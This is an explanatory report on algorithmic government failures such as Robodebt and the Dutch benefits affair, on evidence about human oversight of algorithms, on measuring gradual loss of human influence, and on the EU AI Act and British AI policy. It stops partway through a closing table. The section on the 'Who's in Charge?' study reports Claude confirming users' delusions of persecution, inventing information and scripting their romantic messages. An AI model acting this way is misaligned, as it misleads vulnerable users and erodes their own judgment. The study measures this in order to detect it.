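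Of these bodies, only the Federal Court could rule publicly on the method itself, and the government nearly avoided a ruling. Victoria Legal Aid first acted for a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, but the department reduced her debt to zero, which left little for a judge to decide. The lawyers then acted for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, and this time the government conceded. Publicly funded lawyers had to find two suitable clients before the government would answer clearly about a programme that affected over 400,000 people.

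The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed Robodebt at the beginning of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. About four-fifths of the scheme's reviews came after that point. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government counted 220,439 reviews before 2017 under the online system and 928,751 under the two versions that followed.

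### Giving the money back

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement. It collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each. It announced in May 2020 that it would refund the money, and it cancelled the debts it had not collected.

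A class action brought another $112 million in a 2021 settlement. The matter might have ended there, but voters changed the government in 2022, and the new government set up the Royal Commission, which published thousands of documents. Lawyers used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. They can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, in some cases without proving further loss, or ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the individual payments are expected to start in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme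 ended.

The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the two settlements and all the debts the government withdrew, so a large part of it appears to be money that nobody owed.

Giving people their money back could not undo all the harm, including the years they had spent believing they were in debt. The judge noted many documented cases in which people's deaths were connected to the debts, and the new settlement includes a category for close relatives and partners who became mentally ill as a result of such a death.

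### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Keeping a person between the computer and the citizen, which seems to be the lesson of Robodebt, does not always prevent harm. The Netherlands did this, and tens of thousands of families were still badly hurt.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the system gave them no reason for the score.

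The model selected many of the people whom officials checked, but people and the law caused most of the harm that followed. Parents could lose a whole year's benefit, which might be tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parents lost homes, jobs and marriages. An internal lawyer warned in 2017 that the authority was treating some of them unlawfully, but her superiors set the advice aside, much as Australian officials did with the legal advice they received. Journalists and two members of parliament kept raising the matter. After a parliamentary inquiry called it an unprecedented injustice, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, though his party won the election two months later.

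In the Netherlands, recognised victims receive at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised over 40,000 of them, but many were still waiting for a decision on further losses. Australia could calculate most of its refunds from its own payment records, while the Dutch authorities have to work out what a lost house or business was worth and how much of the loss was the government's fault.

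### Does a human reviewer help?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and concludes that the vast majority of the research suggests people can't provide the protection the policies promise. People may follow an algorithm's bad advice (automation bias) or overrule its good advice. Green also thinks the policies do harm, because they make officials feel safe adopting a flawed system and let its makers and buyers avoid blame. He proposes instead that an agency be required to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned form of oversight works.

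Two experiments published in 2025 support him. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. At the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without biased advice, people picked white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its recommendations about 90 per cent of the time. Participants in both experiments had little information besides the applications and the advice, and nobody's livelihood depended on their decisions, so working officials might take more care.

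There is some evidence that they do. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault made a child-welfare tool show staff wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could look up family records and had the caller's account, whereas the Dutch officials had a file and an unexplained score.

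Human reviewers seem to help when they can gather information themselves, have time to do so and can overrule the machine. The system before Robodebt met these conditions, since an officer could call an employer and drop the case. A law that only requires a human signature doesn't restore them. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and its effectiveness will also depend on what reviewers are able to do.

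Even good reviewers may become less useful as AI improves. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people alone were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI alone was better. Agencies with better AI will therefore be able to argue, sometimes correctly, that a human reviewer adds mistakes. Someone who has lost a benefit may still want a person to hear an unusual story and take responsibility for the answer, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

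### Repairs since 2023

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, many of which directly address the failures in the timeline. It recommends that budget proposals include any advice that they need legislation, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. It also recommends that departments look for tribunal decisions that raise wider legal questions, and that the tribunal publish the important ones so that someone can consider them together. The government accepted 56 of the recommendations at least in principle, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out those on the budget process and the Ombudsman.

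The recommendations about automation have fared worse. The Royal Commission wanted the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. In The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, complained that neither existed. She described a new program that sets the level of support for older people. A human assessor enters the information but can't change the result. Someone who appeals can get another assessment, but the program decides again. She wrote that experts were already warning of inaccurate results. Chaney is campaigning for her own proposed law, but if her description is right, the government has again removed human assessors' power to overrule a computer.

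The law professor Terry Carney, who had ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member, is more positive about the reforms as a whole. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that they protect individuals better and may help with harms to whole groups, but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems. One obvious reason is pressure to save money, which still exists.

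### How much of this would work for AI?

Robodebt is good evidence for trusting ordinary institutions. Benefit recipients won even though they could not strike or take their taxes elsewhere and had far less influence than the ministers who accused them. This counts against the theory that people lose their protection once the state no longer depends on them, at least while the courts remain independent and other people's votes still matter.

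But Robodebt was unusually easy to correct once it reached a court. The system had other faults, such as counting some earnings twice, but its central mistake was averaging income, which a lawyer could explain in a sentence and a judge could check against payslips. A model that weighs hundreds of factors might treat each person wrongly for a different reason, leaving no single rule for a court to strike down. Most victims of Robodebt could also find out about their debts, even if the first letter never reached them, because the government collected money from them, sometimes out of their benefits or tax refunds. If a program gives someone eight hours of care a week, she may never learn that another system, or a person, would have given her twelve.

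The people who corrected the error were also independent of the system that made it. Carney did not use the department's software to decide whether its debts were valid, and Victoria Legal Aid did not need it to prepare a case. If tribunals, auditors and legal advisers come to rely on similar AI models, they may overlook the same mistakes. The department had also stopped investigating most cases by hand only about three years before it had to start asking for proof again, so it still employed people who knew how. Aged care assessors who spend ten years entering data for a program they can't overrule may be much less ready to make the decisions themselves again.

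## Trying to measure human influence

An aged care assessor who can no longer change a program's answer has lost some influence over who gets help, but no official statistic records that loss. A government cannot respond to many such losses until somebody can detect them. Influence is harder to measure than jobs or money because it is a matter of cause and effect. Most statistics only count what happened, but measuring influence requires estimating whether the economy, the culture or the state would act differently if people wanted something different.

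### The proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for each of the three systems they worry about. Few of them have good data today:

| Area | Proposed indicator | Data today |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Official figures every quarter |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | None, since national accounts treat AI profits as income from capital |
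| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes | No regular series |
| Economy | Spending by AI systems without supervision | No regular series |
| Economy | Wealth in AI-heavy industries compared with human-centred ones | Profits by industry, but no agreed way to sort the industries |
| Culture | Share of popular content that people mostly made | Scattered estimates, because AI writing is hard to identify |
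| Culture | How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Surveys and companies' own records |
| Culture | AI's ability to move people, persuade them or create ideologies | Some laboratory tests |
| State | Complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can follow them | Anyone can analyse published laws |
| State | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Partial lists from some governments, with little on security |
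| State | Whether voting and similar methods still change outcomes | Occasional academic studies |

No regular data exist for the indicators that would measure human influence most directly, which cover company decisions and unsupervised spending. Firms could start collecting some. For example, a payment system could record whether a person approved each payment, although spending would look supervised even if a clerk approved 400 payments an hour and hardly checked them. Other indicators are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. A law that most people can't understand is not necessarily a sign of disempowerment by AI, because tax law was incomprehensible to most people long before AI.

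Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and at what level a loss of influence becomes critical. A regulator would still need to answer both questions even with every number in the table.

### Labour's share of income

The labour share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The American labour share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share reached 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010.

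Other measures of workers' share of income give different levels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 per cent of GDP. For the whole economy, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues used another source and described the share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century.

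Part of the difference comes from how the figures treat the self-employed. Nobody can observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for her work rather than profit, so the bureau assumes that her hourly pay is the same as that of an employee in her sector. The 49.6 per cent figure counts only employees.

A record low looks like the first sign of gradual disempowerment, but the fall started too early for today's AI to have caused all of it. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates its beginning to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The latest drop also has a more ordinary explanation. The labour share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the bureau's first estimate for the second quarter of 2026, labour costs per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent and prices at 7.0 per cent.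 Starting from the previous quarter's 53.7 per cent, one quarter at those rates gives

53.7 × (1.013 ÷ 1.070)^(1/4) = 53.0

which is very close to the 52.9 per cent that the bureau first published. Prices had outrun pay. Businesses had not cut back on people overall, since hours worked were 0.2 per cent higher than a year before. AI might still have weakened workers' ability to demand raises, but the labour share can't show whether it did.

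The labour share can also move independently of human influence. Suppose a bank's loan officers start approving whatever an AI system recommends. The bank pays the same wages, so the labour share doesn't change, even though the officers no longer make the lending decisions. If a warehouse buys robots to lift boxes, the labour share may fall even though people still make every important decision.

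Figures on business use of AI have a similar weakness. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. A bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts as a user, and so does a lender that lets a model refuse loans. Adoption could approach 100 per cent with people still making the important decisions, or stay low while a few very large firms handed many of those decisions to AI. In late 2025 the Census Bureau also broadened its question, which had covered only the use of AI to produce goods or services, to include any business function, so the older and newer answers aren't directly comparable.

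### Searching Claude conversations for disempowerment

Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues took a more direct approach in *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026. They looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

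They needed a definition that would fit a single conversation, so they defined a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an AI system might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into valuing it less, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS is not disempowered.

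A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the rating was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user's regret at having sent a message. The researchers also grouped similar conversations and summarised them without identifying the users.

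| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Moderate or severe conversations in the groups | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 7,200 | 0.048% of all conversations |
| Of value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 7,883 | None found |
| Of actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 13,172 | 0.018% of all conversations |

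Severe potential was rare. Reality distortion was the most common kind at that level, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer but still above one in 10,000. When moderate cases are included, distorted actions become the largest group, so which problem is most common depends on where a regulator sets the threshold. The researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

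In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and said how many hours to wait before replying. Users came back for the next message, and some later regretted what they had sent. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

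These rates depend on how well Claude judges conversations with Claude. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" passes even when a person would call the case severe. Small errors also matter a lot when counting something rare. If the classifier wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The rates could also be too low, because the first screening missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and people who act on bad advice may never return to say so.

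To look for change over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell again at the end of the period. The sharp rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months. A change in topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Perhaps users became more willing to confide in Claude. Or perhaps, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people rated those mistakes, and troubling conversations became a larger share of the rated ones.

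Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Approval fell well below average when the transcript showed that they had acted against their own values or judgment, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. This is a problem for anyone who relies on Lindblom's watchdogs, because people would complain least where they don't realise that anything is wrong.

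Developers partly train assistants on such preferences, so the researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. For each of 360 invented conversations designed to provoke bad answers, Claude wrote 32 answers and the preference model chose among them. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as Claude's answers in general. Training Claude with this model would therefore not have fixed the problem or made it much worse, at least on those examples.

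The study is valuable evidence about how people use one chatbot, but it provides little evidence about whether they are losing control of institutions. Sharma and his colleagues acknowledge this and note that the larger process could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A programmer who hands her whole job to Claude would normally score zero, and software makes up about 40 per cent of the conversations. The data also track conversations rather than people, so they can't show whether someone who asked for one message in March was asking for fifty by November. Other companies' models and users may differ, and only those companies can check. The researchers published their instructions to the classifiers so that others could repeat the analysis, but a regulator would still need access to the transcripts.

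### How long a trend takes to appear

Even with a perfect indicator, it would take time to distinguish a trend from ordinary variation. Suppose the labour share measured human influence exactly and fell by 0.5 percentage points a year, more than twice its average rate of decline since 1960. Suppose also that each annual figure differed from the trend by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, independent from year to year.

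An analyst fits a straight line through *n* annual figures. The uncertainty in its slope, called the standard error, is

0.8 ÷ √(*n*(*n*² − 1) ÷ 12)

She divides the slope by its standard error and compares the result with a threshold. In the usual two-sided 5 per cent test, the threshold is set so that she would report a trend only one time in twenty if there were none. When she has few figures, the threshold is higher because she also has to estimate the noise from them.

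| Annual figures | Standard error | 0.5 ÷ standard error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.253 | 1.98 | 3.18 |
| 6 | 0.191 | 2.61 | 2.78 |
| 7 | 0.151 | 3.31 | 2.57 |
| 8 | 0.123 | 4.05 | 2.45 |

She needs seven figures before the expected trend passes the test, and by then the share has already fallen by three points. Even then, she has only about a three-in-four chance of detecting the trend, because noise may hide it. If the share fell by 0.2 points a year, close to its actual average since 1960, she would need eleven figures.

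Noise in economic data is rarely independent, since a recession or a boom affects several years in a row. The ordinary test then mistakes long swings for trends. If the correlation between one year's noise and the next is 0.5, it will find a trend in about 26 per cent of long records that have none. A common correction multiplies the standard error by √((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation. With the same thresholds as before, this delays detection:

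| Correlation between one year's noise and the next | Annual figures needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 12 |

The correction is rather too conservative for short records, but this is hard to avoid because seven figures are too few to estimate the correlation reliably.

Statisticians also revise the figures. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a first estimate of 54.1 per cent for early 2026. In June, Quartz (2026) reported a revised figure of 53.7. The 0.4-point difference is almost a full year of the example's trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) announced in March that the share had hit a record low of 53.8 per cent at the end of 2025. The first estimate of 54.1 per cent for the next quarter was also a record low, so the bureau must have raised the 2025 figure in between.

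Small revisions in random directions do little damage. Even if they added independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 points to every figure, seven figures would still be enough. A change of method that shifts several years' figures in the same direction does more damage. If the bureau raised the last three of the seven figures by 0.8 points, the estimated decline would shrink by about a third, to 0.33 points a year, and the analyst would no longer expect it to pass.

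She would need only five annual figures if she used the American series, which goes back to 1947, to establish how large the noise normally is. Five would also be enough if she accepted one false alarm in five instead of one in twenty. That might be sensible for a loss that is hard to reverse, but a government would then have to explain why it had restricted a useful technology on evidence it would reject for a new medicine. Neither method would establish whether AI caused the decline. Because the share was already falling before modern AI, she would have to show that it was falling faster than before, which takes longer than showing that it is falling.

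AI developers work much faster. Anthropic alone released Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 between May and November 2025. Even at five models a year, it would release thirty between the first and the seventh annual figure. By the time the test detected a trend, most of the models that contributed to it would be obsolete, and people might have built their work around newer ones.

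### Five regulators and one total

Splitting the monitoring among agencies slows detection further. Suppose five regulators each watch a different indicator, and each indicator falls by 0.5 points a year with the same noise as before. Each regulator would need seven annual figures to detect the decline. An office that held all five sets and looked for a common trend would need only four from each, because random errors in one set tend to cancel those in another. It would find the trend three years earlier without any new data. The gain would be smaller if the same recessions disturbed all five indicators.

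Agencies with separate duties may also have good reasons to be satisfied. If taxes on AI companies fund a basic income, for instance, the labour ministry sees that household incomes have held up, and the tax office finds it easier to collect from a few large companies than from millions of workers. The courts, with AI drafting their judgments, report shorter waits. Each agency can truthfully call its own change tolerable or even an improvement, but together the changes make the state need its people less. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to track how changes in one system affect the others, including AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation.

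Combining the indicators into one index would raise the problem that Lindblom saw in the root method. Someone would have to decide how many points of the labour share are worth one point of the share of music written by people, and any weights would be a political choice. One way to avoid weights is to count how many indicators got worse. If there were no underlying trend and each indicator were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would fall in the same year only about 3 per cent of the time, so such a year would deserve attention whatever the weights. But this test would be insensitive, because with the trend and noise in the example, all five would fall together in only about one year in seven.

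### Signs that a rule has drifted

Scholars of policy drift have also struggled to measure it. In *From metaphors to measures*, Rocco and Thurston (2013) argue that scholars had described several kinds of gradual change without clear evidence to distinguish them. Besides drift and layering, they discuss conversion, in which people use an existing rule for a new purpose. They propose observable indicators for these processes and check them against earlier research on political economy.

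Their proposal suits AI policy because it involves measuring the rule, which is more manageable than measuring the influence of a whole society. If the rule that an official must sign every benefit decision is drifting, officials will spend less time on each file and overrule the computer less often. With layering, the legislature might keep the right to a hearing before a person but add a quick online appeal, and the sign to watch would be the share of claimants who still got a hearing. The distinction matters because a drifting rule needs updating, while a layered one may only need a change to the newer rule on top of it.

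A falling rate of overruling is still ambiguous, because the program may have improved. An agency could find out by planting errors. Each year it might mix 200 invented claims containing known mistakes with the real ones. If officials caught 150 of the mistakes in the first year but only 40 in the fifth, the requirement to sign would have lost most of its value as a check. The faulty child-welfare scores in Allegheny County were an accidental test of this kind, and the staff there did fairly well.

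Planted errors come closer to measuring influence than anything in the official statistics, because they show whether a person's judgment changes the result. They work only where somebody knows the right answer, as with a benefit calculation, and most decisions by a company's board or a cabinet have no known right answer. An agency might also be reluctant to test its own staff and publish the results. Australia's Department of Human Services avoided appeals that could have produced a public ruling against Robodebt, so an outside auditor would probably have to plant the errors.

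## The European Union's AI Act and Britain's step-by-step approach

An auditor can test human reviewers only if the law requires human review and gives someone the power to inspect it. The European Union has tried to settle such questions for nearly every industry in one law, the AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024. Britain has left them to its existing regulators. *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism* (Gikay, 2024) compares the two and defends the British approach, which it traces to Lindblom. The EU has since amended its law and Britain still has no general AI law, and both facts test the paper's argument.

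### How the AI Act works

The Act regulates AI by risk, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It bans a few practices, such as rating citizens by their social behaviour or using AI to manipulate people into harmful decisions. It allows high-risk uses under strict conditions. It mostly requires disclosure of the use of AI for chatbots and faked images, and it does not restrict most other software.

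A use of AI can count as high-risk in two ways. It may appear in Annex III, a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Or the AI may be part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law.

The maker of a high-risk system must control its risks, check the data behind it, keep records and, before selling it, confirm that it meets the rules. Article 14, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces, also requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. But as with the Dutch childcare benefits, these abilities may help little if they don't know why the system flagged a case.

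The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet these duties.

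The drafters expected their lists to go out of date, so they let the Commission add or remove high-risk uses and change the computing threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The threshold is likely to need changing because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The Commission must also review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, but it can't ban a new practice or add a ninth high-risk area by itself.

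### Gikay's case against the list

Gikay mainly objects that a closed list misses some dangerous systems and catches some harmless ones. A bank might use AI to look for money laundering and wrongly flag customers because of their religion or origin. The Act lists AI that the police use to investigate crimes, but the bank is meeting its own legal duty to report suspicious payments, so Gikay thinks its system falls outside the list. The list also leaves out a tool that predicts migration across a whole region, because it covers tools that assess individual migrants.

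His example of the opposite mistake is a delivery robot. Its legal category depends on whether it has a seat, how many wheels it has and how fast it goes. If that category requires an outside safety check, the robot counts as high-risk even in a warehouse where it rarely comes near people. He cites an industry estimate that compliance costs between €193,000 and €330,000, which a small company might not be able to afford. For 40 per cent of the 100 AI systems in one study, researchers could not tell whether the system was high-risk.

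Gikay blames the EU's product safety laws for how the Act classifies AI. The Commission wanted the Act to fit existing rules for machines, toys and lifts, so it sorted AI much as those rules sort goods. He would prefer a general principle that any use likely to harm the public interest is high-risk, with a list of examples as guidance. EU data protection law already works this way when it requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data.

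His incrementalism has four parts: separate rules for each sector, reliance on existing law, evidence of actual harm, and easy revision. He illustrates the third with live facial recognition. He reports that in seven years of using it, up to the end of 2023, British police did not wrongly arrest anyone it had misidentified, because officers checked its alerts before acting. An independent review of six trials by London's police found a success rate of about 19 per cent, which by itself sounds like a good reason for a ban.

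This is a fair warning against judging a system by its error rate alone. But an arrest leaves a record, whereas Gikay's figure doesn't count people whom the police stopped, questioned and released. Evidence of a gradual loss of influence would take even longer to appear.

Another of his examples weakens his case. To show that the EU's list has gaps, he points to the more than 700 British Post Office branch managers prosecuted because of faulty accounting software. Those prosecutions went on for years under the kind of existing British laws and institutions he wants to rely on.

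Gikay admits that sector regulators can overlap, focus on narrow goals or treat similar risks differently, and he warns against copying America's patchwork of privacy laws. He also thinks Britain went too far by giving its regulators principles without a legal duty to apply them. His remedy is a central AI Authority to coordinate the regulators, under what he calls the UK AI Act. That was only a bill, introduced by a member of the House of Lords, and it lapsed before the 2024 election. Britain therefore lacks the authority he considered essential for coordinating the separate regulators he defends.

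### The Digital Omnibus

Gikay predicted that the EU would find the AI Act hard to amend, partly because changing a celebrated achievement would send an awkward political message. The Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the Act entered into force, and they became law about eight months later.

The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and binds every member state. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) notes how late it came: the official text appeared on 24 July, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The main dates are now:

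| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two more bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
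| High-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

Article 14 is among the delayed rules, so the Act does not yet require human oversight of any high-risk system.

Legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply were late, and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. Under an earlier version of the amendments, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The adopted law has only the fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but the rules could start before the standards are ready.

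The delay also adds sixteen months of new systems to those exempt from the high-risk rules. The rules don't apply to a system that is already in use when they start, unless someone later makes significant changes to its design. A bank that installs a lending model on 1 December 2027 could therefore use it for as long as it likes without meeting them. Under the original timetable, it would have had to install the model by 1 August 2026. Frequent redesign will still bring many of the added systems under the rules.

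Some other changes move towards Gikay's position. Legislators took most machinery out of the Act's ordinary high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. A seatless delivery robot may now come under machinery law instead. AI that only adds convenience to a product no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. The Commission can also waive parts of the Act where another product law protects people equally well. But legislators did not change the Annex III list, so the gaps Gikay found in it remain.

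The two new bans cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Legislators added them after such tools had become widespread, and Gikay wanted a flexible system to respond to evidence in this way. Legislators also weakened a duty already in force. Since February 2025 companies had had to try to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they need only support staff in learning about it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, therefore isn't quite right to conclude that legislators rolled back nothing already in force.

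AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, stresses in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act's basic approach has survived. The rest of the design is less complete, because in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed companion law that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. What remains resembles Etzioni's mixed scanning, in which one broad decision is followed by a long series of small ones, here about dates, standards and exceptions.

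The comprehensive design still mattered because protection would have begun on 2 August 2026 if nobody had acted. Governments that wanted a delay had to propose it, argue for it and vote. The American federal minimum wage, by contrast, rises only when Congress votes to raise it.

### Britain's path to the Manchester Compact

Britain's policy began with a March 2023 white paper that set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Existing regulators would apply them within their own fields, at first without any legal duty to do so. Later that year the government created what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but can't compel developers to cooperate. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but has not introduced a bill.

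Some of the law this approach relies on has become weaker. When Gikay wrote, British data protection law banned many important decisions made entirely by computers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most of them, provided that people can challenge the result and ask for a human to intervene. Parliament made that change as part of a much broader data law, not as a decision about how far machines should govern people's lives.

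Since September 2026 the British government has concentrated on seeking an international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the British government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover.

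On 29 November the AI Security Institute warned Burnham in a letter that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, also quotes its view that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on more capable systems. The next day Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact," which he hopes to agree in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

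- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The institute will publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a British AI law will have to wait for an international agreement, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

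This order makes sense for limits on the most powerful models, since most of their developers are abroad. It makes less sense for AI in British public offices, where Parliament could guarantee claimants a human decision whatever the G20 agrees. Britain can also postpone a bill without a vote, by not introducing it, whereas the EU had to pass a law to postpone its protections.

### A bank, a hospital and a benefits office

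Suppose that in 2029 a bank lets an AI system decide who gets a loan, a public hospital lets another decide which scans a doctor needs to see, and a benefits office lets a third decide claims. All three systems are new. Under present law, the checks would be roughly these:

| Decision | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | The maker certifies its own system, the bank assesses the effect on people's rights, and financial supervisors can inspect | The bank assesses the risks to personal data, and the financial and data protection regulators can inspect |
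| Scans | An independent body checks the system as a medical device, and the medical devices authority can inspect | An independent body checks the system as a medical device, and the medicines and care regulators can inspect |
| Benefit claims | The maker certifies its own system, the office assesses the effect on people's rights, and a national AI authority can inspect | The office assesses the effects on privacy and equality, and courts, auditors and Parliament can examine the results |

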